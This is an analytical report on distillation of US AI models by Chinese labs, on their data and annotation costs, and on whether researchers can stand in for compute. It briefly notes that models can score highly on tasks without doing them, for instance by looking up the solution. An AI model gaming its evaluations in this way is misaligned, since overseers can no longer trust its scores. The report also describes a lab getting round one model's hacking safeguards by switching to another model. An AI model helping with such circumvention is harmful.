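In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy (CyberScoop). They put the volume of distillation at billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024, according to MeriTalk. They said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but did not say that it directed them (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

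China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, added that the agencies had given no evidence. The ministry had said in July that many US companies distil Chinese models. In at least one clear case, the American lab Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 to start the post-training of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot, which developed K2.5, publishes the model's weights and allows this use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. The ministry is right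 that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, but the US complaint is mainly about using models' outputs without permission.

OpenAI followed on September 30. It had noticed 16,000 suspicious prompts on July 24 and 25, and it said people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't sure all of the activity was connected and published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. The activity peaked more than a week after K3's launch, so the prompts from the peak can't have contributed to that model.

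A little evidence comes from outside the companies and governments involved. Some researchers build a kind of family tree of models by comparing which words and phrases each one overuses. Based on one such analysis, DeepSeek seems to have switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini as a source of training text. Epoch AI isn't sure how strong this evidence is, and it has heard equally unconfirmed suggestions that Anthropic trained on text from DeepSeek's models.

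### From exchanges to tokens

Lambert estimated 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave him 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns. The table applies the same range to every count. The later figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026. The table leaves out Anthropic's June figure for Alibaba because it covers a period that overlaps with the later figure's.

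| Source of the count | Lab | Period | Exchanges | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | up to February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | up to February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | up to February 2026 | 13 million | 130 to 325 |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4 to 10 |
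| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1,500 to 3,800 |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 230 to 575 |
| Anthropic, September | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 120 to 300 |
| Johnson, on OpenAI's count | Moonshot, in part | July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

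Lambert's range was a guess about the February traffic, and the true length of an exchange could be quite different. In a long coding session, each request usually repeats the earlier conversation, so new text may be a small part of the total. Some exchanges also weren't for training. Anthropic says that most of Z.ai's traffic over one ten-day period went into cleaning data, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed on its answers. But the counts leave out anything Anthropic missed and nearly everything the labs got from other companies' models.

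For comparison, the starting examples for Olmo 3's post-training came to 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers a set ten times as large very reasonable. MiniMax and Moonshot could each have filled a set that size from Claude by the summer of 2026. Lambert thinks the February volume could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, though it published no figures. But a lab needs only a limited number of starting examples. Alibaba's total would be 5% to 11% of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro, far more than anyone uses for starting examples. If the estimate is right, Alibaba either discarded most of it or also used it earlier in training.

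The February figure for DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges with Claude, is harder to judge. Lambert called its effect negligible because there were so few examples. That still seems closer to right, even though the exchanges could contain nearly as many tokens as the set that taught R1's skills to the Qwen models. That set concentrated on reasoning, while DeepSeek's exchanges also covered grading and politically sensitive questions.

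CNAS takes R1's entire set of examples to be 6.4 billion tokens and says that the February total, even divided among the three labs, would exceed that by orders of magnitude. An equal split would give each lab only 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. The actual split was unequal, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than R1's set.

The volume also limits how much grading a rival's model can have done. Grading just one attempt in each of K3's 51.2 million sandboxes would have taken Claude more than twice as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July. Claude may have graded some of K3's attempts, but Moonshot must have scored most of them in some other way.

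Collecting this much text is cheap for a lab. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, MiniMax's 130 to 325 billion tokens would cost $1.3 million to $3.3 million, or 1% to 2% of the $141 million it spent on R&D compute in a year. The agencies said in their advisory that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure does exclude any such data, but at the same price even 100 billion tokens would have added only about $1 million. Distillation saves the lab the cost of developing the teacher model, which is much larger than any bill for its answers.

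### Whether distillation explains the narrowing gap

The fullest survey of distillation in China is a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which AsiaOne carried in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies have built software to automate it and hired specialists to prepare the material. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the government documents contain no instructions to distil American models.

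The individual projects that Reuters described are small or narrow. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. The review shows that distillation is common, but papers like these can't show how much it contributed to a lab's best model.

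A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and Reuters gave no measurement from either.

CNAS makes the most detailed case for a large effect. It mainly argues that several well-funded, technically strong firms in a highly competitive market have put a lot of effort into distillation, which would be a remarkable mistake if distillation didn't help them. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". It adds that China has fewer companies selling expert-written data, so its labs may depend on American models for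 such data.

This is good evidence that distillation is worth its cost, but not that the benefit is large, because distillation costs so little that even a modest benefit would justify it. Beren has another explanation for the lack of a data industry in China. American labs pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, while Chinese labs get much of the same quality far more cheaply from a model. If that became impossible, he expects Chinese labs to hire their own experts.

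A direct measurement would require training the same model twice, once with distilled data and once without. As CNAS says, no outside analyst has the lab's base model, its data or the collected outputs, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones on science, mathematics and coding, and are further behind on abstract puzzles. CNAS points out that distillation would produce this pattern, since technical skills may be easier to extract, but a lab would also produce it by using scarce compute on the skills customers pay for.

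Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges with DeepSeek in July 2026, but DeepSeek had released its V4 preview in April, so those exchanges could only have helped the updated V4-Flash of July 31 or a later model. Before V4, Anthropic had found only 150,000 exchanges. Unless DeepSeek took far more from Claude than Anthropic noticed, distillation from Claude can't explain much of V4, though distillation from other companies' models might. This weakly supports the Chinese side's view in DeepSeek's case. The US official's view is easier to believe for Alibaba, whose traffic was a thousand times larger.

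### Where distillation stops helping

The clearest limit on distillation is the student model's size. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities, and the Qwen results show large losses at much smaller gaps. This matters for a lab short of compute because its models are smaller than the leaders'. If Liang Wenfeng's figure for the largest US models is right, K3 is nearly eight times smaller than they are. The 7-billion-parameter student was only five times smaller than R1, and it kept about 70% of R1's score on AIME and GPQA.

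The gains from distillation are also narrow, because the student improves most on work like the questions the lab chose to ask the teacher. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models do better on the benchmarks they were prepared for than in general, which fits the longer lags that open models show on private tests. Lambert thinks that distilled examples help most when a lab moves into a field where it has little experience. He gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US labs are far ahead. Even there, the lab still has to filter the data, write more examples, and refine the model with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

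A rival's outputs can't replace that last stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because they contain moves that the student wouldn't make. The lab also needs varied tasks and reliable ways to score them, which Beren considers the usual bottleneck. Lambert concludes that distillation mattered more before labs scaled up reinforcement learning and that its share of final performance is now falling. He has also found that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Open projects have struggled to update their training recipes with newer and stronger teachers, and smaller teachers have sometimes worked better.

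Leading companies can also keep their best models off the market. Anthropic says that it has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it doesn't sell to the public. Restricting access has had mixed results. Anthropic says that Z.ai's staff, while preparing GLM-5.3, tried to collect hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to another US company's leading model, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. GLM-5.3 could still write complete exploits. A lab that can't learn from the best model can often use the second best, and if one Chinese lab makes progress and publishes its model's weights, the others can learn from those.

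Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of labs that build on distillation may not hold up as companies get better at blocking it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the investor's newsletter Interconnected, instead predicts a temporary setback that would be worst for independent labs such as Moonshot, since large companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Neither prediction has been properly tested.

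A student model can overtake its teacher when the lab has privileged access to the teacher and adds good training of its own. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet, which was at one time better than the larger Opus, and he credits much of this to good distillation from Opus. A lab that sees only a rival's written answers, some months after the rival finished the model, has neither the teacher's probabilities nor the time advantage.

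### A working figure

For a lab that pre-trains its own large models and does its own reinforcement learning, a reasonable guess for 2026 is that distillation gives a gain of 1.5 to 3 times in effective compute on broad tests. Epoch AI's several-fold estimate supports the upper end, but it probably overstates the gain for such a lab, because some of the evidence behind it comes from finished base models or from teachers from the same company. Lambert's and Beren's accounts point to the lower end. Olmo 3's sixfold saving is a sensible ceiling. For one narrow skill the lab has just started to work on, the gain could be ten times or more, as the MATH results suggest, but that is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

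For DeepSeek's V4, the lower half of the range fits the evidence better, because Anthropic had found few exchanges before the release. The agencies say DeepSeek also distilled GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2024, so the figure could be larger. For Alibaba's 2026 models, the upper half is more likely.

$A$ already includes the gain from distillation, whatever figure the analyst picks for it. Some of the small models used to estimate the catch-up rates of 10 to 20 times a year were trained on stronger models' answers, so multiplying such a rate by a separate factor for distillation would count the same gain twice.

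## Judging whether training data is the limit

A lab that can't or won't distil a rival's model has to find its training data elsewhere. How hard that is depends on the stage of training. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens of public text. Post-training uses examples that skilled people write or grade (annotation) and simulated workplaces where a model practises during reinforcement learning (task environments). A lab may have more than enough of one kind of data and far too little of another.

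### Public text

A compute-constrained lab would run short of chips before it ran short of text. According to Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), the world has about 300 trillion tokens of public text and labs are close to exhausting it, but the known training runs have used much less. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, a ninth of the stock, and Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, about a twentieth. Pre-training V4-Pro on all 300 trillion would have taken $8.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or about five months' work for all of the roughly 20,000 chips DeepSeek had by May 2026.

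Much of the 300 trillion is presumably junk or repetition, so the useful part may be far smaller. But the leading labs draw on the same stock and have to filter it too. Labs can differ in how well they filter, and this seems to matter a lot, since better data cut the compute needed 12-fold in Patel and Han's small training runs. Chinese companies seem to agree. In August 2026 ByteDance set up a separate department for pre-training data, and a month earlier the social media company Xiaohongshu hired an early member of DeepSeek to run its own.

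Chinese text is scarcer than English text, making up about 1.3% of public web pages against more than 52% for English, as 虎嗅网 reports. Much of the good Chinese writing is also inside apps that outsiders can't copy from. This scarcity hurts a model's Chinese more than its mathematics or coding. It probably also favours Tencent and ByteDance, which own some of those apps, over DeepSeek.

### Expert examples and task environments

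An environment determines what a model can do, such as running code or clicking buttons, and what happens when it does. Each task adds an instruction and a grader that scores the attempt. The environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the task might be to build a table of revenue by region. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment companies and AI labs and found that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000.

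Chinese labs pay similar prices. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a full recording of someone doing a complex task.

A high price doesn't guarantee good data. 虎嗅网 describes a Beijing lab that ordered 100,000 legal, medical and programming examples at 50 yuan each. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan, the next one at 12 to 15, and the students who did it earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per example. The lab could check only 3% to 5% of the examples, so the contractors polished the first 5% and filled in the rest with scripts.

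Nathan Lambert heard a milder version of the same complaint when he visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* reports that researchers found the domestic data industry relatively poor and often built environments themselves. ByteDance and Alibaba have in-house labelling teams that can help. Smaller labs have to use researchers for more of this work, so a shortage of good data also leaves them less time for research.

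Chinese labs can also buy from American companies. According to *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026), ChinaTalk named nine US vendors in connection with work for Chinese labs and said that data it had reviewed indicated that one of them, Mercor, sold coding environments to Alibaba. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), Kourabi and Patel say they believe another vendor, Surge AI, sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai. They judge that these environments account for a large part of the improvement in Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but give no measurement. The US government could block such sales, and an article in Lawfare has already called for restrictions on them.

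### What the labs spend

No lab publishes its data budget, so an analyst has to estimate it from spending plans, vendors' revenue and company accounts. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) gives Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $614 million, 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI subtracted compute and staff costs from total expenses, which gives an upper limit on what they paid outside vendors.

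| Buyer | Period | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | year from September 2025 | over $1 billion (discussed) | environments | Barber and Denain |
| Mercor's model-company customers | January to June 2026 | about $560 million | all purchases from Mercor | 周 |
| Six largest Chinese labs | one year, reported November 2026 | about $500 million | purchases from US labelling companies | EconoTimes |
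| Chinese labs together | 2026 | $150 million to $300 million | high-end data | 虎嗅网 |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | at most $86 million | everything except compute and staff | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | at most $48 million | everything except compute and staff | Epoch AI |

The two totals for China appear to conflict, since the labs can't spend $500 million on US data out of a budget of $300 million. The difference may be because the larger figure covers all kinds of labelling and the smaller one only the most advanced. The larger figure is also weakly sourced. Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

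If the $500 million figure is right, the six labs spend about $83 million each on average, a twelfth of what Anthropic discussed spending on environments alone. The gap in purchased data is therefore about as large as the 11-fold gap in R&D compute between Anthropic and Z.ai, as we would expect if labs buy the two in rough proportion. This leaves out annotation by a lab's own staff, which is probably a larger share of the total in China.

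### Liang Wenfeng's two explanations

In the leaked investor minutes, as translated by The Low Down, DeepSeek's founder Liang says that half of the company, including half of its core researchers, is labelling data. He adds that high-end labelling costs as much in China as in the US, so DeepSeek labels the cheaper data first. By November, according to 虎嗅网, as many as nine in ten DeepSeek researchers were doing data-related work. That category is broader than labelling, so the two figures don't show that the share has grown.

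Liang blames the gap in annotation on both cost and time. He says US labs started earlier, while Chinese labs had been working on it seriously for only about half a year and already had enough money to expand as fast as possible. Both explanations can be true if money limits how much annotation a lab can eventually buy, while hiring and checking limit how quickly it can expand. Barber and Denain's interviewees support the limit on speed. One founder said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling, and that experts are easy to find but hard to manage.

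Checking takes so long partly because models can score highly without doing the task, for instance by looking up the solution. Well-known tasks can also be faulty. OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, and 硅星人 reports that about three-fifths of the 138 problems in one check had substantive flaws.

Liang's remark about time is more credible than most of what he said about resources, since he was telling people about to invest that their money wouldn't fix the problem quickly. His forecast that Chinese labs would largely solve it within a year deserves less weight, because investors would want to hear that.

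According to Zhang, he also said in the same meeting that every difference from the US comes down to compute. That contradicts the earlier point only if he meant that more chips would close every gap today. The shortage of chips may also have caused the shortage of annotation. A lab with few chips has little use for tens of thousands of tasks because it doesn't have the compute to train on them, so it gets little practice in making them.

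The cost of training on a task shows how this could happen. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, an environment company, that labs spend about $2,400 on compute for each task, more than most tasks cost to make. Suppose DeepSeek gave a fifth of its chips to reinforcement learning, at $2 per chip-hour:

| DeepSeek's chips | Reinforcement learning compute per year | Tasks it could train on at $2,400 each |
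|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (upper limit before March 2026) | $35 million | about 15,000 |
| 20,000 (May 2026) | $70 million | about 29,000 |

DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. In this example, the older stock of chips could not have fully used that many tasks in a year, while the newer stock could have used more. The chips delivered in spring 2026 would therefore have moved the limit from compute to tasks, without any change in the number of tasks. The one-fifth share is an assumption, and DeepSeek probably spends less than $2,400 per task, which would make tasks run out sooner. The example also leaves out DeepSeek's additional tasks in mathematics and other subjects.

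### Turning compute into data

A lab with spare chips can make some of its own data. Together AI, a cloud company, ran one of Alibaba's large Qwen models on 51,000 coding tasks and recorded 258,000 attempts, of which 155,000 passed the tests that came with the code. A much smaller Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on this data, solved 59.4% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified.

Buying 258,000 records of human work from Chinese vendors at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each would cost $38 million to $115 million. Generating the same number of attempts with the model would cost about $260,000, assuming 100,000 tokens per attempt at $10 per million tokens. The two aren't equivalent, since human records show how people really work. Large synthetic data projects can also be expensive, and Olmo 3's took millions of GPU-hours.

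Programs can also make the tasks. SWE-rebench, a project that Kourabi and Patel describe, started with 450,000 code changes from GitHub and used a model to work out how to install each program. It kept only the changes for which a test failed before the fix and passed after it, which left 21,336 tasks, or about 5% of the changes. Another method is to have a model plant bugs in working code.

All of this works because tests can check code automatically. Someone has to decide what makes a legal memo or business plan good, so compute is a poorer substitute for experts there. Synthetic data of unknown quality is common in the Chinese market. 虎嗅网 quotes Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher, as saying that most small data start-ups sell almost only synthetic data and at most have someone glance over it.

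Extra compute also gets more out of the tasks a lab already has. In group-based methods such as DeepSeek's GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score. If it solves a hard task 2% of the time, the chance that $n$ attempts include at least one success is

$$1 - 0.98^{n}$$

which is 15% for 8 attempts and 73% for 64. A lab that can afford only 8 attempts per task therefore learns nothing from most of its hard tasks, and it needs easier tasks or worked examples from experts. This may be one reason why, as one founder told Barber and Denain, labs that are behind tend to prefer worked examples to reinforcement learning.

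### Testing for a data limit

If data of some kind holds a lab back, adding more of it at fixed compute should raise scores in the matching skill. Let $S(T, K)$ be the score after training on $T$ tasks with compute $K$. Two extra runs are enough to compare the inputs:

$$\Delta_T = S(2T, K) - S(T, K) \qquad \Delta_K = S(T, 2K) - S(T, K)$$

Tasks are the tighter limit if $\Delta_T$ is larger than $\Delta_K$, and compute is the tighter limit if it is smaller. If both are near zero but doubling tasks and compute together raises the score, the lab needs more of both. In the $\Delta_T$ run each task gets half as many attempts, so a lab with little compute may see no gain even from excellent data.

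The best published example comes from a vendor, Mercor (2026), which trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B on 1,928 expert-written tasks covering consulting, corporate law and similar office work. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share the model solved on the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, a gain of about four times the sampling error. At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million, at most about 2% of what Z.ai spent on R&D compute in half a year. A Qwen model with only 3 billion active parameters, trained with the same method, overtook Claude Opus 4.5 on these tasks.

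The result suggests that Qwen had been trained on too little office work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data. Mercor compared the model before and after training, so the gain could come from the new tasks, the extra compute or both. A control run would use the same compute on tasks Qwen had already been trained on. An earlier experiment has the same problem. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) nearly doubled an open model's pass rate with fewer than 1,000 examples, and took the near-linear rise in its score during training as a sign that more data would help further. The rise could equally mean that the model needed more training on the examples it had. Mercor sells the data and wrote the test, so the gain on office work in general may be smaller.

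Training on one skill can also improve others, which makes it harder to tell what the model lacked. Surge AI trained a smaller Qwen model on long office tasks that involved no coding, and its scores on software engineering benchmarks rose anyway. An analyst who saw only the coding scores might conclude that the model had lacked coding data, when it may have lacked practice at planning over many steps.

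According to 虎嗅网, large Chinese buyers now run a version of this test on their data vendors. They train with and without each vendor's data and permanently drop vendors whose data adds nothing. The same batch sometimes helps one lab and not another, so a vendor's success with Qwen is only weak evidence that its data will help DeepSeek.

DeepSeek hasn't published such a test, but its July update to V4-Flash comes close. Extra post-training alone lifted Flash past the V4-Pro preview on several benchmarks, so pre-training compute was evidently not the main limit on those skills. The update doesn't show how much of the gain came from new tasks and how much from extra reinforcement learning on old ones. Liang put half of his core researchers on labelling, which suggests that DeepSeek expected a good deal from the data.

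## Judging whether researchers are the limit

DeepSeek has fewer people left for research because so many of its core researchers are labelling data. Hiring more would help only if DeepSeek could find good researchers and if they could get much done without more chips. The evidence that Chinese labs can find good researchers is fairly strong. It is harder to judge whether researchers can make up for missing chips, and the best estimates disagree.

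### Who builds DeepSeek's models

Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five major papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with a US institution, 31 of them for only one year.

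One study used citation counts to test the popular idea that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced. The median DeepSeek author had 249 academic citations, compared with 338 for the median author on OpenAI's o1 report. But the median was 501 among the core team of 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers.

Citations are a poor measure of whether someone can run a training job on thousands of chips, and the career data look unreliable. The US employers in the study include Pfizer, a children's hospital and a fuel cell company, so the database has probably confused some DeepSeek authors with other people of the same name. It also shows Liang Wenfeng moving back and forth between the US and China, although he studied at Zhejiang University and then ran a hedge fund in China. Such errors add false foreign affiliations, so the true share of authors trained only in China is probably higher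 than 55%.

The two researchers updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, after DeepSeek released V4. The pool had grown to 356 authors, and 53.5% of those with known affiliations had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Median citations had risen to 681, partly because many people cited DeepSeek's 2025 papers.

Among the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. That figure doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers return from abroad, because those who stayed in the US to work for a company like OpenAI wouldn't appear on a DeepSeek paper. Epoch AI believes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there, while Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees* that a growing number are going back. Whatever the return rate, DeepSeek built its models mostly with people who never left China.

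### Pay and movement between labs

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. The US salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for lower prices in China. The comparison leaves out share options, which DeepSeek now gives to important and long-serving staff. DeepSeek is valued at more than 500 billion yuan (about $74 billion) and has only a few hundred employees, so the options could be worth far more than the salaries.

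Pay at China's largest technology companies has also risen quickly. According to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an ordinary researcher who trains models now earns 2 to 3 million yuan ($290,000 to $440,000), about double the baseline a year earlier. A doctoral intern in a core area can earn 5,000 yuan a day. So DeepSeek has to compete for people with ByteDance and Tencent as well as with OpenAI.

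These companies are paying partly for what researchers remember, including a model's "recipe", meaning its size, its mix of data, the order of its training stages and the tricks that made it work. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, so someone who already knows which ideas failed can save an employer more in compute than they cost in salary. 智能涌现 gives the example of Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5, who joined Moonshot and worked on Kimi K3's post-training for coding, an area where Z.ai was strong. Hiring can replace chips in this way, but only if another lab has already run the experiments.

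China's experienced people are spread over many teams. A headhunter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people there can lead a large pre-training effort. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites another recruiter's estimate that about a dozen companies can still afford heavy pre-training. That would be about 17 leaders per company. Recruiters profit when talent seems scarce, so 200 may be too low. Liang told investors that the US has perhaps three companies building such models and that China has far too many, which wastes resources. He expects three or four serious competitors to remain in China. If he is right, each could have 50 or more of these leaders and a larger share of the chips.

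### Liang's view of talent

In the minutes, Liang says that talent isn't a bottleneck for DeepSeek. He attributes the difference in skill between Chinese and American researchers to compute, because a lab with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and its researchers gain less experience. He also told investors that talent shortages never last, according to The Low Down. Companies once struggled to find web developers and airline pilots, he said, and training solved the problem within a few years.

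The argument about experience is plausible, because people can learn to train models on ten thousand chips only at the few companies that have that many. An analyst therefore can't treat talent and compute as fully separate inputs. Some of the current skill gap comes from an earlier shortage of chips, and that part would take a year or two to close after new chips arrived.

Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sees a different weakness. He told the January 2026 conference in Beijing that China has an enormous number of very strong researchers, who quickly reproduce and improve on anything others have proved possible. But he said China may not have enough people willing to take very risky bets, according to ChinaTalk. He blamed the economic environment and business culture as well as the individuals. If he is right, this shortage would matter much more to a lab trying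 to get ahead than to one catching up.

Liang also said something that seems to contradict his first statement. He said that money and resources were not a problem, and that keeping its team together was the only core interest DeepSeek couldn't compromise on. He called losing that stability the company's biggest risk, as 财经故事荟's *年薪千万不如估值百亿* (2026) reports. The two statements are consistent if good new researchers are easy to find but a team that has trained four generations of models together is hard to replace. Liang also had a practical reason to stress keeping the team together, because his listeners were investors who could otherwise have funded start-ups founded by his staff.

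DeepSeek was losing core researchers at the time. Luo Fuli went to Xiaomi in November 2025, Wang Bingxuan to Tencent at the end of the year, Ruan Chong to a self-driving company in January 2026 and Guo Daya to ByteDance in April, according to 投资界's *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026). All four belonged to the core team of 31. The Hoover update counted 31 people in the core team after V4, but that count includes people who have left, because DeepSeek still credits them. It marked ten of V4's nearly 300 authors as having left. The company had therefore lost about 3% of its authors but at least 13% of its core team. 投资界 has heard of very few departures since the first funding round and the options.

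DeepSeek also wants more people. In June 2026 it said it aimed to at least double the size of every department (Hale, 2026, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*). That suggests Liang expects extra staff to be useful, although some of the jobs were for product managers, whose work doesn't depend on research chips.

### The estimates of substitution

The earlier formula for research effort, with equal weights on compute and researchers, is a special case of the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function

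$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $L$ is researchers, $\gamma$ is the weight on compute and $F$ is the lab's research effort. The elasticity $\sigma$ can be estimated from what labs buy. A lab that wants the most research for its money spends on each input until the last dollar adds the same amount either way, which implies

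$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \sigma \ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $w$ is the cost of a researcher and $r$ is the cost of a unit of compute. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, a lab with $\sigma = 2.58$ will use 28% more compute per researcher. A lab with $\sigma = 0$ won't change the mix at all.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the labs used far more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two looked like strong substitutes.

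They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the lab's real training runs. In place of $K$, they used the number of such experiments that the lab can afford,

$$E = x \frac{K}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

where $K_{\text{train}}$ is the lab's training compute and $x$ reflects how well small tests predict large runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, $x$ is 1,000. Training runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even though chips became cheaper. The estimate for $\sigma$ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one can't be told apart from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

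The choice between the two versions depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that this is still unclear. The data can't settle it either, because there are only 27 observations, and DeepSeek's cover just 2023 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year. This makes $E$ constant, so the second estimate measures whether labs changed their headcount when prices changed, at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it drops to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently.

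*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls these results inconclusive and suggests some better tests. The easiest is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The larger of the first two answers identifies the tighter limit. The third answer helps estimate $\sigma$. In a CES function, the inputs are complements if the product of the two separate speedups is less than the joint speedup, and substitutes if it is greater. For example, answers of 1.1, 1.6 and 2 times imply complements, since 1.1 × 1.6 is 1.76, which is less than 2.

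### A lab with a twentieth of the chips

Suppose that a leading lab has 100 units of research compute and 100 units of researchers, and that a smaller lab has equally many researchers but only 5 units of compute. With equal weights on the two inputs, the leader's research effort is 100. The smaller lab's depends on which estimate is right:

| Estimate | Effort now | With compute doubled | With researchers doubled | Researchers needed to equal the leader |
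|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 2.58$ | 41 | 46 | 76 | 2.7 times as many |
| $\sigma = 0.89$ | 20 | 29 | 26 | about 110 times as many |
| $\sigma = 0$, models as large as the leader's | 5 | 10 | 5 | no number is enough |
| $\sigma = 0$, models a tenth as large | 50 | 100 | 50 | no number is enough |

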